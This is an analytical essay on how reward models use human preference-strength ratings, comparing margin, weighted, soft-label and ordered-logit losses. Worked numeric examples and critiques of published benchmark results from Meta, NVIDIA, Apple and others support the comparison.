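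Past the target, the loss pushes the gap back down. This brake is strong for weak preferences and faint for strong ones, because its force can't exceed 1 − p. A "negligibly better" pair with a very wide gap gets a downward push of nearly 0.35, while a "significantly better" pair gets at most 0.05. Another way to see this is to rewrite the loss. Since log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ, it equals

−log σ(Δ) + (1 − p)Δ

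which is the plain loss plus a charge for every unit of gap.

Soft labels may help even if they don't reflect preference strength. *GRAM* (2025) describes reward models trained with label smoothing, which gives every pair the same soft target, and presents it as critical to their performance. Apple's developers found that their soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin, but showing that the strength ratings were responsible would require a comparison with a single soft target for all four categories. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the company's next report, describes a similar way of training the reward model.

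*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects to weights and soft labels, as it does to margins, because they don't follow from a model of how raters choose a category. Soft labels can be partly defended, because if 75% of people would agree with every "slightly better" label, a target of 0.75 would give the loss the same minimum as the plain loss with a very large number of raters. Liu and colleagues build their theory on this reading, and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which concerns policy training, estimates the probability from votes or AI scores. But Apple's targets are settings that its developers chose. A target of 0.95 would be badly wrong for a pair like the two "Jabberwocky" recipes, on which strong preferences can split evenly.

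Soft labels can also make use of ties. A target of 0.5 pulls the gap between the two rewards towards zero, whereas a margin or a weight requires one response to be preferred. NVIDIA could have trained this way on the 22% of pairs whose ratings averaged zero. Liu and colleagues found that replacing some untied pairs with the same number of tied pairs improved their reward models.

### The same two pairs under each loss

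The next table applies all three losses to one pair from the top category and one "slightly better" pair. It uses Llama 2's large margins, NVIDIA's weights and Apple's targets. A negative push narrows the gap.

| Pair | Method | Loss at Δ = 1 | Push at Δ = 1 | Push at Δ = 3 | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | Margin, m = 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.50 | None |
| Much better | Weight, w = 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.14 | None |
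| Much better | Soft label, p = 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.003 | 2.94 |
| Slightly better | Margin, m = 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.12 | None |
| Slightly better | Weight, w = 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 | None |
| Slightly better | Soft label, p = 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 1.10 |

The margin raises the gap needed for a low loss, so the strong pair still gets half the maximum push at a gap of 3. The weight gives the strong pair three times the push of the weak one at every gap, including when the model ranks both pairs the wrong way round. With soft labels, the gap can overshoot its target. At a gap of 3, the strong pair is almost exactly on target, and the weak pair is too far apart.

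Comparing loss values across these methods is misleading. Under soft labels, the "slightly better" pair has the higher loss at a gap of 1, although it has almost reached its target. Its loss can never fall below 0.56, because an uncertain target always leaves some loss.

The methods differ more when raters disagree. Suppose a reward model must learn a single score gap (A minus B) for many similar pairs, each with one response of type A and one of type B. The table gives the best-fitting gap for each method, with the same settings as before.

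| Labels | Plain loss | Margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% "A much better", 40% "B much better" | 0.41 | 2.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 60% "A slightly better", 40% "B much better" | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −0.12 |
| 20% "A much better", 80% "B slightly better" | −1.39 | −2.11 | −0.29 | −0.45 |

In the first row, everyone feels equally strongly, so the weights cancel and the gap stays at its plain value. Only the margin widens it. In the second row, weights and soft labels both put the minority's choice ahead, because they count each strong answer as more than one vote.

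The last row is the earlier example, in which no nonnegative margins could put A ahead. Weights can if they differ enough, and with Yang and colleagues' weights of 10 and 1, A would lead by 0.92. That is desirable only if the 20% who prefer A really care that much more, which we can't tell from the ratings alone.

The scaled loss still has a clear meaning because σ(Δ) estimates a share of votes weighted by preference strength. This equals the share of people who agree only when everyone feels equally strongly.

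### Dropping weak pairs

The simplest way to use strength is to give pairs with weak preferences a weight of zero and treat the rest alike. Anthropic did this in 2022 with pairs at the weakest step of its scale. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) infers that Anthropic kept only pairs in which one response was considerably better, but the rule required only a preference above the lowest step. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta went further in Llama 3's post-training, merging "significantly better" with "better" and discarding all other pairs.

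Dropping weak pairs removes many doubtful labels, but it can also discard much of the data. In HelpSteer2-Preference, dropping "slightly better" would remove about 3,000 of the 7,118 usable pairs. The reward model would also lose most of its training examples of close comparisons, which become more common as the models generating the responses improve. When annotators disagree, dropping weak labels can even make a minority preference look unanimous. In the last row of the table above, removing the "slightly better" labels leaves only people who prefer A.

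If weak labels are better than guesses, giving them a small weight should in principle work better than discarding them. OpenAI's finding that its less confident labels still helped is consistent with this. A soft label is a gentler option because it limits both a doubtful label's influence on training and the score gap it can produce. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels reduced what the reward model learned from wrong and ambiguous pairs but didn't help it separate similar responses, while a margin helped slightly.

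Recent evidence on dropping pairs comes from policy training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scored responses against a checklist and kept the pairs with the largest differences, measured either overall or on a single item. The choice of measure hardly mattered when 20% or 40% of the pairs were dropped, but dropping 90% sharply reduced performance on both benchmarks. The paper concludes that some harder pairs are worth keeping, though the smaller dataset could also explain the fall.

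The pairs with the strongest labels may not be the most useful. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected pairs by comparing the policy's current gap between the two responses with a target gap, which worked better than existing selection measures. By that standard, the model would learn little from a "much better" pair that it already separates widely, but a "slightly better" pair that it ranks in the wrong order may still be worth training on.

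## Can the distances between categories be learned from the data?

Meta's margins, NVIDIA's weights and Apple's targets are all numbers that developers picked. Statisticians have long estimated such numbers from data with the ordered logit model, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* uses to train reward models.

In this model, a rater perceives the reward gap with some random error. Thresholds divide the possible gaps into intervals, one for each answer on the scale, and the rater gives the answer whose interval contains the perceived gap. If the error follows a logistic distribution, a single threshold at zero gives the Bradley-Terry model, and two thresholds, equally far above and below zero, give Rao and Kupper's model with ties. Peter McCullagh described the general method for ordered answers in 1980, and Agresti applied it to graded comparisons in a 1992 paper that reprints the typewriter-ribbon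 data.

### From a reward gap to seven probabilities

Let Δ be response A's score minus response B's, whichever one the rater prefers, because the model has to predict direction and strength together. For an answer whose interval runs from l to u,

P(answer) = σ(u − Δ) − σ(l − Δ)

The first term is the chance that the perceived gap is below u, and the second is the chance that it is below l. The outermost intervals have no outer limit, so the first term is 1 for the top category and the second term is 0 for the bottom category.

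NVIDIA's combined labels take seven values, including zero when raters split, so they need six thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 3, and the reward gap is 1.5. In the table, the loss is −log P, and a positive push widens A's lead.

| Label | Interval | Probability | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | above 3 | 0.182 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| A better | 2 to 3 | 0.195 | 1.63 | 0.44 |
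| A slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 0.354 | 1.04 | −0.11 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.150 | 1.90 | −0.61 |
| B slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | 0.090 | 2.41 | −0.85 |
| B better | −3 to −2 | 0.018 | 4.00 | −0.96 |
| B much better | below −3 | 0.011 | 4.51 | −0.99 |

The push on the gap Δ is σ(u − Δ) + σ(l − Δ) − 1, where u and l are the upper and lower ends of the label's interval. It is zero when the gap is in the middle of the interval. For "A slightly better" the middle is 1.25, so this label pulls a gap of 1.5 down a little. Only the two outermost labels have no gap at which the push is zero.

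For "A much better", the loss simplifies to −log σ(Δ − 3), which is Llama 2's loss with a margin of 3. Lowering a margin always lowers Llama 2's loss, but lowering the top threshold here also shrinks the interval for "A better", which raises the loss on pairs with that label. The labels on both sides of a threshold therefore constrain its value.

The distances can be learned from how often raters use each answer. The log-odds that a label falls above a threshold t are Δ − t. In the example, 37.8% of labels would be "A better" or stronger, and 18.2% would be "A much better". Those shares have log-odds of −0.5 and −1.5, which differ by 1, the distance between the two thresholds. For a pair with a gap of 0, the shares would be 11.9% and 4.7%, and their log-odds would again differ by 1. As with the plain loss, the reward model has to estimate these shares from pairs it treats as similar.

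### Other ways to fit the thresholds

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also tests an all-threshold loss, which Rennie and Srebro proposed in 2005 for other kinds of ordered data. It treats each label as six yes-or-no answers (is the gap above −3, above −2, and so on) and adds up their logistic losses. At a gap of 1.5, the label "A slightly better" has a loss of 1.16, close to the 1.04 in the table. "B much better" has a loss of 12.16 instead of 4.51, because the gap is on the wrong side of four thresholds and not far from the other two.

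The losses also differ in the size of their gradient with respect to the reward difference when the reward model gets a pair badly wrong. Under the likelihood loss, the gradient's size approaches 1 for every label strength. Under the all-threshold loss, it approaches 4 for "slightly better", 5 for "better" and 6 for "much better", so this loss acts like a mild version of NVIDIA's weights.

The paper's formula for the all-threshold loss has an indexing error that gives "A slightly better" the same interval as a tie and leaves the top interval without a label. The numbers above use the intervals in the table instead. If the researchers' code has the same error, their experiments understate how well this loss works.

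A developer can learn all six thresholds separately, or make them symmetric around zero and learn only three. The paper proves that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two responses reverses the raters' answers. Calling A much better than B is the same judgment as calling B much worse than A, so uneven praise and criticism shouldn't break this symmetry, as the paper suggests it might. If the responses appear in random order, only a position effect should make the thresholds asymmetric. Ratings in HelpSteer2-Preference slightly favor the second response, and separate thresholds could account for some of that bias. Symmetric thresholds still usually did better on benchmarks, perhaps because the bias is small.

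### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If the score gap for every training pair falls in the interval for its label, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss. In the example, doubling everything gives a gap of 3 in an interval from 1 to 4, and the loss for "A slightly better" falls from 1.04 to 0.49. Multiplying by ten instead lowers it to 0.007. The ratios between the distances stay the same, but the data don't determine their overall size in this case.

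Labels in the wrong interval counteract this growth, because their loss rises roughly in proportion to the multiplier. But a large model that sees a small dataset many times can fit most of the labels, and the researchers trained for eight passes. When they set no limit, the thresholds and scores grew together throughout training.

They address this by adding λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. They report that the best values of λ ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset. The method therefore replaces several hand-set margins with one hand-set constant. This constant also affects the distances between categories, because squaring penalizes the outer thresholds most.

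With λ at 0.1, the thresholds, especially the outer ones, stayed level for long stretches and then jumped. The researchers excluded checkpoints saved during these jumps from their evaluations. The learned thresholds may still be useful for training, but they can't be used to measure how far apart raters place the categories, because their values depend too much on λ and on when training stops.

### Predicting preference strength on new pairs

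A reward model with thresholds can predict a label for a new pair by checking which interval the reward gap falls in. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested this on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. For comparison, the researchers trained reward models with a margin, a weight and soft labels, froze them, and then fitted thresholds to their reward gaps. The last row of the table gives the approximate accuracy of predicting a tie for every pair, calculated from the labels in the whole dataset.

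| Method | Exact label | Within one step | Within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Weight, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Always predicting a tie | 22% | 55% | 83% |

The ordered logit model learned something about preference strength, since it beat the constant prediction by 8 points at matching the exact label and by 17 points at coming within one step of it. The other three models did worse than the constant prediction on every measure, which suggests a problem with how the thresholds were fitted.

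The paper fitted the thresholds on the same pairs used to train the reward models. After five passes over those pairs, a model has partly memorized them, so its reward gaps there don't reliably indicate its gaps on new pairs. Thresholds fitted on fresh pairs should do at least about as well as always predicting a tie, because widening the middle interval enough makes every prediction a tie. The paper concludes that learning the thresholds and scores together is essential, but this comparison is too weak to show it.

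The paper also reports about 55% exact accuracy and 85% within one step for a model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on that dataset's validation pairs. HelpSteer3 has over four times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, which probably helps. Its labels are also easier to guess because most of the dataset clusters around "better" on each side. There, a model that gets the direction right and always answers "better" would never be more than one step off, except on ties. The researchers also used validation pairs to choose the checkpoint, though they chose by accuracy on direction. The result on the 448 HelpSteer2 pairs is the better guide to how well the method predicts strength on a small dataset.

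### Training on corrupted labels

In another experiment, the researchers corrupted some of the HelpSteer2 training labels and measured accuracy on RewardBench, which tests only which response is preferred, not by how much. They either moved a label one step up or down at random, staying within the scale, or replaced it with any of the seven labels at random.

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved one step | Replaced at random |
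|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label one step, with up and down equally likely, did no visible harm. These errors aren't systematic, so they don't fit the paper's explanation that the thresholds absorb systematic errors.

A simpler explanation is that moving a label one step never reverses a preference. "A slightly better" becomes either "A better" or a tie, so its average position on the scale stays the same. "A much better" either stays the same or drops one step, so on average it still ranks above "A better". The corrupted labels therefore still contain nearly everything a reward model needs to learn which response is preferred. Random replacement, by contrast, reverses three in seven of the preferences it replaces.

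The experiment included only the ordered logit model, so it doesn't show whether a plain Bradley-Terry model would be less robust. Accuracy also dips at 75% and recovers at 100%, which suggests that training runs can differ by several points by chance.

### One set of thresholds for everyone

A better test would give each rater a consistent habit, such as saying "much better" too readily. The ordered logit model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* assumes that all raters share the same thresholds, which is doubtful given the earlier evidence on how people use scales.

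Suppose one group of raters says "much better" when they perceive a gap above 2, and a stricter group does so only above 4. For pairs with a true gap of 3, the first group would use the label 73% of the time and the second 27%. A shared threshold of 3 is a fair compromise if the groups rate similar pairs. But if each group rates a different kind of prompt, a reward model with that threshold would infer a gap of 4 for the first group's pairs and 2 for the second's.

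In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor's raters handled the multilingual prompts and another's handled the rest. Separate thresholds for each vendor could account for differences in how strict the raters are, but the vendors would have to rate some of the same pairs. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether one vendor's raters were stricter or the responses they compared were more evenly matched.

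The model also assumes that the random error is equally large on every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues drop this assumption for DPO, but they use fixed margins and don't model the categories. The ordered logit model also can't represent strong preferences that are split evenly between two responses, as with the two "Jabberwocky" poems. At a gap of zero, the example thresholds give each "much better" answer a probability of only 0.05.

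Another problem is that the model describes one person choosing a category, while each label in NVIDIA's data combines several people's ratings. The two inner thresholds therefore partly measure how often raters disagree.

### Predicting a rating for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies ordered categories to each response separately. A language model takes the prompt and one response as input. The method rescales the model's next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 to sum to 1, which gives a distribution over quality levels. The loss is the negative log of the probability that a rating drawn from the chosen response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected response's.

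Suppose there are three rating levels instead of nine. The chosen response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected response has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen response gets the higher rating with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. The two tie with probability 0.26, and the loss counts a tie as a failure. Training shifts the chosen response's probability towards the top rating and the rejected response's towards the bottom one.

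This method needs only plain choices, so it doesn't learn what "slightly better" means. It uses the average rating as its final score, and this assumes that the steps from 1 to 9 are equally large. Developers can also label individual responses "good", "normal" or "bad", which steers their ratings towards 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively.

Training the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of the method's own loss lowered its benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points. On a role-playing test, a Bradley-Terry model scored 66.3% overall without a margin and 67.9% with one. The new method scored 68.1% without the quality labels and 70.2% with them. In that test, the distribution alone therefore improved on the margin by only 0.2 points, and the labels added another 2.1.

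The paper is only partly right that a distribution can also capture disagreement by having several peaks. For the two poems, each distribution could peak at both 1 and 9, but the method draws the two ratings independently, so it would predict a tie half the time even though every reader has a strong preference.

### Reward models that write a graded verdict

NVIDIA has also trained generative reward models, which write out an analysis before they judge. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had such a model rate each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and then give a verdict from 1 ("Response 1 is much better") to 6 ("Response 2 is much better"). They trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

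−|error in rating 1| − |error in rating 2| − |error in verdict|

and subtracted 100 if the output broke the required format. If the human ratings are 4 and 2 with a verdict of 2, and the model gives 4 and 3 with a verdict of 3, its reward is −2.

This sets the distances between verdicts by hand and makes them equal. Confusing the two "slightly better" verdicts (3 and 4) reverses the preference, but the penalty is one point, the same as for confusing "much better" with "better". The spacing matters less here than for a margin. When the model is unsure of the human verdict, the answer with the lowest expected penalty is the median of the plausible verdicts, which doesn't depend on how far apart they are.

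The best of these models scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4% for the best conventional reward model trained on the same dataset. The two models started from different base models, so the gain may not come from the graded verdict. The higher-scoring model also uses more than 100 times as much computing per judgment.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a later NVIDIA report, describes a larger judge trained the same way and used to train a chat model. For each prompt, the chat model writes 16 responses. The judge compares each response with the next, and the last with the first, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. A response's reward, before adjustments for length, is its average helpfulness rating over its two comparisons.

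The training code uses the verdict only when the two helpfulness ratings are equal. It then adds 3.5 minus the verdict to the first response's rating and subtracts the same amount from the second's. If both responses are rated 4, a verdict of "slightly better" separates them by 1 point, "better" by 3 and "much better" by 5. These gaps are also set by hand, and they are odd because two responses with equal ratings can end up further apart than responses rated 5 and 1, which differ by only 4 points.

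*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge but compares every pair of responses. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described comparing each response with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4, and averaging scores on separate rubrics instead of using a single overall score.

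## Do margins make reward models more accurate?

A direct test is to train two reward models that differ only in their loss and compare how often each ranks new pairs correctly. Researchers have published few such tests with human strength ratings. In the tests from 2023 and 2024, margins raised average accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but these results are now mainly of historical interest because the field no longer uses those base models and benchmarks. The broadest recent comparison omits the plain Bradley-Terry loss from its main results.

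### Llama 2's small gains

Touvron and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, with no margin, the small margins and the large margins. They tested each version on pairs held out from Meta's own data. The table gives the accuracy of each version in each strength category, along with that of Meta's two final reward models, each tested on its own kind of data.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
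|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Helpfulness, small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Helpfulness, large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Final helpfulness model | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Final safety model | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

The gain is largest for the strongest preferences, as Meta intended. The large margins raise accuracy by 1.6 points in that category but lower it by 0.2 points in the weakest.

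Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of its 14 weekly batches, so the helpfulness test set has at most about 14,000 pairs. If adding the small margins changes whether the model is right on 10% of them, the overall gain of 0.5 points has a 95% interval from about 0 to 1. The gain of 1.6 points on "significantly better" pairs is less likely to be noise. The averages imply that these pairs make up at most a third of the test set. Under the same 10% assumption, the interval for their gain is 0.7 to 2.5 points if they make up a third of the set, and 0.2 to 3.0 if they make up 15%.

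These intervals account only for the random selection of test pairs. Results also vary slightly when the same model is trained twice, and Meta published only one result per loss. The weakest category provides a rough check on this variation because its margin is zero in both sets of margins. Its accuracy still rose by 0.5 points with the small margins, about as much as in the two middle categories. Either the margins on stronger pairs also improved accuracy on weak ones, or the increase is just variation between training runs.

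Accuracy varies far more between preference categories than between losses. The final helpfulness model is right on 80.7% of the pairs with the strongest preferences and 54.7% of those with the weakest, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop comes from disagreement among raters. If only 60% of raters would prefer the same response in each pair, even a perfect model would match the labels only 60% of the time.

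Average accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mixture of pairs. Moving 10% of the test pairs from the top category to the bottom one would lower the final model's average by 2.6 points, five times the gain from the margin. Meta's data shifted toward the bottom category as Llama 2 improved.

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. Mistakes on those pairs are worse, but as a chat model improves, fewer of its responses differ that clearly, so the pairs where margins help most become rarer.

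### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

Meta removed the margin a year later because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the improvements from it diminished as the data grew. The paper publishes no figures. The explanation is plausible, since a larger set of comparisons contains more of the disagreements and chains of wins that reveal how much better one response is than another, so annotators' strength ratings add less.

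Meta also made the margin less useful by training the reward model only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". Under Llama 2's large margins, every remaining pair would have a margin of 2 or 3. These margins are nearly constant, so they give the model little information about which preferences are stronger.

Raters also edited some of the chosen responses to improve them, and Meta trained on rankings that put the edited response first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one last. Raters gave a strength rating only for the original pair, so Meta would have needed another rule to set margins for the edited response.

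Meta then used the reward model mainly to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, which requires only a correct ranking. Meta's decision to remove the margin is therefore good evidence that margins weren't worth keeping in its set-up, but weaker evidence that strength ratings carry no useful information. Meta kept using the ratings to select its training data.

### Margins against weights

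HelpSteer2-Preference has the best-controlled comparison that includes the plain loss. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same 6,766 pairs with the plain loss, a loss with margins of 1, 2 and 3, and a loss with weights of 1, 2 and 3. They then repeated the experiment starting from a model they had already trained to predict raters' helpfulness scores for single responses. The table gives the overall scores on RewardBench.

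| Loss | Started from Llama 3.1 | Started from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Compared with the plain loss, the margin added nothing from the first starting point and 0.3 points from the second, while the weights added 1.2 and 1.0 points. The second starting point, the helpfulness model, scored 93.0 before any training on preferences. Training with the plain loss lowered its score to 92.7, the margin left it unchanged, and the weights raised it to 93.7.

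The plain and margin losses tied at 91.5 overall, but their scores differed widely by category. With the margin, the score was 4.1 points higher on safety, 3.1 lower on reasoning and 1.8 lower on the harder chat questions. The margin may help in some categories and hurt in others, or the individual category scores may be unstable.

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a lead of 1.2 points is about 36 pairs. If two models differ in correctness on 5% of pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points. In that case, the scaled loss's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which pairs the benchmark includes, but the margin's 0.3 points could easily be.

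The way Wang and colleagues chose the reported models adds more uncertainty. One pass over the data in batches of 128 takes about 53 updates. They saved the model every ten updates, tested up to four saved versions on RewardBench, and reported the best. They also tried three learning rates for each loss, so each reported score may be the best of up to 12 on that same benchmark. Every loss had the same number of tries, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but which loss scores highest can still depend on luck.

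When reward models were trained from Llama 3.1, the plain loss did best at the highest learning rate tested, so an even higher rate might have helped it. The margin and scaled losses both did best at the middle rate.

NVIDIA's best reward model, which scored 94.1, is not a fair comparison with the plain loss. Wang and colleagues made it from the scaled model in the last row using ExPO, which extends the change training made to a model's parameters. They searched for the best extension factor but did not apply ExPO to the plain or margin models.

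Researchers sometimes use the word "margin" for a weight. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a Bradley-Terry loss "with margin", but the formula multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10 and does not subtract a margin from the reward gap. Each response has its own quality label, and the multiplier is 1 when the two labels match, 3 when they are one level apart, and 10 when one response is "good" and the other "bad". Any gain from this loss would therefore be evidence for steep weights rather than for margins.

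### The same margin for every pair

A margin could also help without any strength ratings, as it does in some image classifiers. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with eight losses on Google's Gemma-2-27B and about 80,000 preference pairs. Two of the losses, the hinge loss and the margin mean squared error, use the same margin m for every pair. The margin mean squared error, (Δ − m)², pulls every gap Δ towards m from both sides.

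| Loss | RewardBench | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
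| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The paper concludes that the plain loss is best overall, but most differences among the top scores are too small to rank the losses. The temperature version divides the reward gap by a constant, which changes the unit of the scores but not the best possible ranking of responses. Its chat score is still 1.5 points lower, presumably because the constant also affects training.

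The researchers retrained the model after removing about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, and its score rose to 94.3. This half-point gain is as large as the plain loss's lead over the hinge loss.

The low score for margin mean squared error is more informative. This loss penalizes a gap above m as heavily as a gap below it, so it pushes every pair toward the same gap, whether the responses differ by an obvious mistake or a small point of style. It makes sense that this hurts accuracy. Llama 2's method uses strength ratings to vary the margin between pairs, so the result doesn't count against it.

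The data may also have slightly favored the plain loss. For one part of the dataset, the researchers kept only the adversarial examples that an earlier version of their reward model, probably trained with the plain loss, ranked correctly.

Other researchers have tried margins that a model estimates for each pair. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports that margins based on the reward model's own confidence improved accuracy.

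### Six losses on three base models

The 2026 comparison in *Beyond Binary Preferences* covers more settings. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with six losses, all of which use the strength labels. The margin, weight and soft-label losses use numbers set by hand, while the all-threshold loss and two versions of the ordered logit loss learn their thresholds. The table averages the results for each loss over the six combinations of model and dataset.

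| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Ordered logit, free thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |

The symmetric ordered logit loss leads on both benchmarks, although it comes first in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. The scaled loss beats the margin loss on RewardBench but loses to it on RM-Bench. Soft labels come last on both, whereas Apple's developers found that they worked better than a margin on Apple's own data.

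We can roughly estimate the uncertainty by treating the six settings as repeated trials. The next table shows each lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Lead on RewardBench | Lead on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled over margin | 1.4 (−2.0 to 4.7) | −0.8 (−3.6 to 2.0) |
| Symmetric ordered logit over margin | 3.1 (1.1 to 5.1) | 1.0 (−1.3 to 3.2) |
| Symmetric ordered logit over scaled | 1.8 (−2.5 to 6.0) | 1.8 (0.6 to 3.0) |

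The data don't show whether the margin or the weight is better. The ordered logit loss clearly beats each of them on only one benchmark. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the six settings are not independent. They share two datasets, and the Mistral and Zephyr models are both chat-tuned versions of Mistral 7B.

The category scores explain why the ranking of the margin loss and the scaled loss changes. On RewardBench, the scaled loss's entire lead comes from reasoning, where it averages 70.0% and the margin loss averages 64.6%. Both average 79.0% across the other three categories. The reasoning gap also varies widely between models. On HelpSteer2, the margin loss was 9 points ahead with Llama and 19 points behind with Zephyr.

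This lead probably has little to do with reasoning. HelpSteer2 excluded prompts about code, and RewardBench's math problems contain the layout clue that Wang and colleagues criticized. The lead disappears on RM-Bench's math and code questions. Models trained with either loss score about 55% on math and 51 to 52% on code, hardly better than guessing.

The margin loss leads on RM-Bench mostly because of safety, where it scores 77.7% and the scaled loss scores 75.1%. On RewardBench's safety questions, the two losses are level. Neither loss therefore leads in the same category on both benchmarks.

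### The missing baseline

The six losses do not include the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so the main results can't show whether any of them is better than ignoring preference strength altogether. A developer could still reasonably conclude from these results that learned thresholds use the ratings better than fixed margins do.

The plain loss appears only in a separate error analysis. There, Llama trained on HelpSteer2 makes 433 errors on RewardBench with the plain loss and 282 with the symmetric ordered logit loss, which implies accuracies of 85.5% and 90.6%. The 5-point gap would be impressive, about four times the largest effect of strength ratings in NVIDIA's experiment.

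However, the counts don't match the main results, where the same ordered logit loss with the same base model and dataset scores 84.3%, not 90.6%. RewardBench gives its four categories equal weight regardless of size, but this can't explain the whole difference. The two analyses must differ in some other way, perhaps in which saved version of the model they used. Comparing the plain loss's 85.5% with the margin's 80.2% from the main results therefore doesn't show that the margin did harm.

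A fair comparison would also need to account for ties. HelpSteer2 has 8,677 training pairs, of which 6,766 have a winner and the rest have a combined rating of zero. A model with thresholds can learn from the ties that two responses should have similar scores, whereas the scaled loss gives ties a weight of zero. Some of the ordered logit loss's lead could therefore come from the extra pairs. Training a model with a plain loss that includes ties, with a target of 50%, would show how much.

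### How much chance could explain

*Beyond Binary Preferences* ran each setting with a single random seed, so it has no direct measure of how much results vary between identical runs, though some of its other results give an indication.

- Moving labels by one step did no visible harm in their label-noise experiment, so the original run and the four runs with moved labels can stand in for repeated runs. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on RewardBench and 1.1 on RM-Bench.
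- The two versions of Mistral 7B typically differ by 1.7 points on RewardBench when trained with the same loss and data. With soft labels on HelpSteer2, one scored 69.4% and the other 80.7%.
- The paper gives two sets of RM-Bench scores for the ordered logit loss with Llama and HelpSteer2. The totals almost agree, at 65.1% and 65.4%, but accuracy on hard pairs is 48.7% in one and 41.8% in the other.

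Unequal tuning makes the problem worse. For the ordered logit loss, the researchers chose the strength of the threshold penalty separately for each model and dataset, and four of the values they tried were in the workable range. They took the margins, weights and soft labels for the other losses from earlier papers. Picking the best of four runs that differ only by chance raises the expected score by about one standard deviation, or 1.5 points on RewardBench. The advantage is smaller if they picked using validation pairs instead of the benchmark, but the ordered logit loss leads the scaled loss by only 1.8 points. Trying Llama 2's small margins as well as the large ones would have made the comparison more even.

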